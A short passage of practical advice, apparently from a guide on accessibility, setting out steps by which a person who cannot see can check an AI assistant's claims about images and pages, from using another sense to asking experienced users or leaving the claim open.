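For most claims the overseer can't check directly, it makes sense to start with the easiest check that could show the claim is wrong. If a mistake could hurt somebody, as with a medicine dose, she should go straight to a person who can check the claim.

1. Use another sense, if it reaches the fact in question. The podcaster can feel the size of the title on a raised print, and a caller can find out whose extension a number is.
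2. Use a source that is unlikely to share the assistant's errors. A new photo is better than a second opinion on the old one, and the file that contains the cover's text is better than either for checking the spelling.
3. Ask somebody with the relevant experience. A few sighted listeners can tell the podcaster whether the cover looks inviting. For the ticket page, the developer needs practiced users of screen readers, captions and magnification.
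4. Leave the claim open. If nobody suitable is available before the deadline, the assistant can report, "The title is spelled correctly in the file. Two models describe the cover as cheerful. No sighted person has looked at it yet."
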